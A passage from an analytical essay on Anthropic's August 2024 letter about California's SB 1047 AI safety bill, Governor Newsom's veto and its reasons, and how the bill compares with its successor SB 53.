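Anthropic's July promise did not oblige it to support the bill, because the promise depended on lawmakers making all of its amendments, and they had fully adopted four of 15. In the August letter, Anthropic gave one reason for its caution, that it was "not certain" of its own conclusion. It may also have wanted to keep some influence over how the state would implement the law, or to avoid a sharper break with the rest of the industry, but the letter mentions neither motive.

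After the bill passed, Anthropic declined to comment on the vote beyond pointing reporters to the letter, according to techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*.

### The amendments of August 22

Anthropic was judging the August 19 version of the bill, which the Assembly amended again the day after the letter. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* records this floor amendment but does not describe the changes.

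The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still contained the main features Anthropic had criticized: the yearly audits, the binding rules for auditors, the checks on cloud customers, the broad whistleblower protections, the court orders and the 72-hour deadline. It also kept features that counted in its favor, the published protocols and the four factors. The final text therefore gives no clear reason to think Anthropic would have judged it differently, and the company was still referring reporters to its August 21 assessment a week later.

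### Three elements for future laws

Much of the August letter was about regulation in general. Anthropic described a dilemma: AI is advancing so quickly that the public needs protection soon, but for the same reason any specific rule may soon be out of date. It thought this explained some of the disagreement among experts over SB 1047. Its answer was a framework that could adapt, built on three elements it considered essential:

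- transparency about companies' safety practices;
- incentives to make those practices effective;
- as little collateral damage as possible.

Anthropic did not mind which mechanism a law used to achieve transparency. It wanted lawmakers and the public to be able to verify that companies followed their plans, and it expected companies to learn from one another and compete to be safer. Incentives were also necessary because a company could be open about a very weak plan.

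Anthropic used the term collateral damage for burdens that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. It worried that if the first laws on catastrophic risk were illogical or onerous, people might associate the whole field with bad regulation. Anthropic blamed some of the opposition to SB 1047 on the bill's proponents, who in its view had underrated this problem "until very late in the process". That can explain only part of the opposition, because most of the bill's prominent opponents still opposed it after the August amendments.

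SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, met the three conditions to different degrees:

| Element | Final text of SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Published protocols and audit reports, with redactions | Published frameworks and reports on new models |
| Incentives for effective plans | Duty of reasonable care; fines only after harm or in the face of an imminent risk | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the company's own framework; no general duty of care |
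| Little collateral damage | Kept the cloud-customer checks and some rules for contractors | Dropped both |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without the hedging of the August letter, even though the bill's incentives are weak. A fine for breaking promises encourages a company to keep them, but not to make good ones. Anthropic argued in its endorsement that mandatory disclosure would stop developers from cutting back their safety programs to keep up with competitors. That is an incentive, but a weaker one than the liability Anthropic had centered its proposal on a year earlier.

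### The forecast about prescriptive rules

Anthropic estimated that prescriptive rules could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", or between August 2026 and August 2027. By its estimates, serious misuse could begin in August 2025, one to two years before anyone knew enough to write detailed rules against it. This helps explain why Anthropic wanted transparency and incentives in the meantime instead of waiting for the science to mature.

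The forecast could not be proved wrong, because Anthropic gave only the earliest date at which such rules "could" make more sense. In September 2025, the company still preferred disclosure rules to prescriptive ones, though it also thought the law should require developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. This does not contradict its 2024 request for less precise testing procedures, which was about describing tests before training.

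By the time Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it had become more willing to accept outside judgment of safety plans, but it had not concluded that AI was ready for rules as detailed as those for aircraft.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) made two main objections in his veto message. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Second, the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

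The objection about size has some merit. Developers can train a small model on a large model's outputs, a technique called distillation, to reproduce some of the large model's abilities cheaply. Because no agency could lower the bill's $100 million minimum, the state would have needed a new law to cover a dangerous model that cost less than that to train.

The objection about use is weaker against this bill. A small model that helps run a power grid may need more supervision than a large one that answers customers' questions, and rules based on use could require it. But SB 1047 addressed what a model might enable anyone to do. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon could use the same general-purpose chatbot others use for recipes, and no rule about hospitals or power grids would apply. thezvi made this argument at length.

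Newsom's point about basic functions was also misleading about who would have had to comply. The bill placed its safety duties on the developer. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had none of those duties unless it fine-tuned the model enough to become a developer itself.

Newsom did not mention Anthropic's remaining concerns, which were audits, court orders, whistleblowers and the incident deadline. Anthropic had told him that the bill's size thresholds rightly focused on well-funded developers and largely spared smaller ones, and in July it had asked that the state be allowed to raise the thresholds but not lower them. Newsom, however, treated the exemption of smaller models as a defect. Both of his main objections would have remained even if lawmakers had accepted all 15 of Anthropic's requests.

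Newsom also said, in agreement with Wiener, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors. Anthropic's deterrence model was not the same as waiting, but it relied on the state mostly withholding penalties until after a disaster, and the August amendments had moved the bill in that direction. On this point, Newsom's stated principles were closer to the July text than to Anthropic's proposal.

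Newsom wanted any such law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about how their abilities and risks were developing. When he announced the veto, he said he would work on this with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other experts. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose recommendations preceded SB 53.

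### Doubts about the stated reasons

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe that Newsom had vetoed it for covering too little. thezvi quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked whether anyone in California believed this was the real reason and accused Newsom of giving in to lobbyists. Michael Cohen, another critic, pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill did not go far enough. thezvi suspected that the real reasons were some mix of concern for the industry, successful lobbying and presidential ambition, and found only one person, the policy writer Dean Ball, who accepted even part of the veto message as sincere.

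Newsom's earlier remarks support these doubts. In September, he had warned of the bill's "chilling effect", which suggests he worried about too much regulation. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thanked him for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, although he had just argued that a law should not overlook smaller models.

SB 53 is stronger evidence, because Newsom signed it a year later even though it also identifies frontier models by computing power, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It also reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A size threshold alone was therefore not enough to make him reject a bill. The working group may have persuaded him in the meantime, or he may have been willing to accept a crude threshold in a law that required less of developers. The second explanation better fits his warning about a chilling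 effect, but none of this proves what he was thinking in September 2024.

### Whether the letter influenced Newsom

The best available evidence is the veto message, and it is inconclusive. Newsom did not name Anthropic or any other company, but several of his points resemble the August letter:

- Anthropic wrote that strategies for reducing risk were "in a state of rapid evolution", and Newsom called them "rapidly evolving".
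- Both wanted regulation that could adapt to new developments.
- Both cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work on guidance about national security risks.
- Both thought California might have to act if Congress did not.

Newsom or his staff may have taken some of these arguments from Anthropic. But the arguments were common in 2024, and other people were also writing to him, including Lofgren and Eshoo, who sent him their objections on August 15. If he did borrow from Anthropic's letter, he still disagreed with its conclusion that the amended bill was flexible enough to be worth having.

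On September 17, almost four weeks after Amodei's letter to Newsom, the odds on the prediction market Polymarket that the bill would become law fell from 46 to 20 percent, according to thezvi, who linked the fall to Newsom's remarks about a chilling effect. Anthropic had told Newsom that its own concerns about innovation were greatly reduced. His remarks suggest that he either did not find this reassuring or gave more weight to companies that disagreed. Google and OpenAI thanked him after the veto.

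### Anthropic's later descriptions of SB 1047

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded to the veto with a statement that thezvi reprinted. He called the bill's final version imperfect but "a promising first step". He wrote that its core was to make developers produce meaningful safety policies and to provide some way of checking that they followed them, which he considered a prerequisite for a large and thriving AI industry. He welcomed Newsom's willingness to keep working on the rules, promised that Anthropic would look for a consensus the following year, and did not criticize the governor. thezvi read this as diplomacy, which seems right, but it was also consistent with Anthropic never having asked Newsom to sign the bill.

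Anthropic described SB 1047 less favorably a year later. When it endorsed SB 53, it contrasted that bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". In the August letter, it had described the protocols SB 1047 required as flexible policies whose details each company could decide.

The 2025 description fits the July text better than the final one, because by late August lawmakers had dropped the Frontier Model Division and limited the fines. It is fair to call the final bill's duties mandates, and a few were technical, such as a shutdown capability and protection against sophisticated attackers. But they were not very prescriptive, because the protections had to be "reasonable" and suited to the risk, and the bill named no test, passing score or security product.

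Anthropic may have been referring to the bill's whole history, including drafts much stricter than the final version. It also had a reason to emphasize the differences between the two bills, since it was trying to persuade Californians that the new one had avoided the old one's mistakes. In the same announcement, however, it asked that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology changed. SB 1047 would have let the Government Operations Agency update the computing thresholds, whereas under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature.
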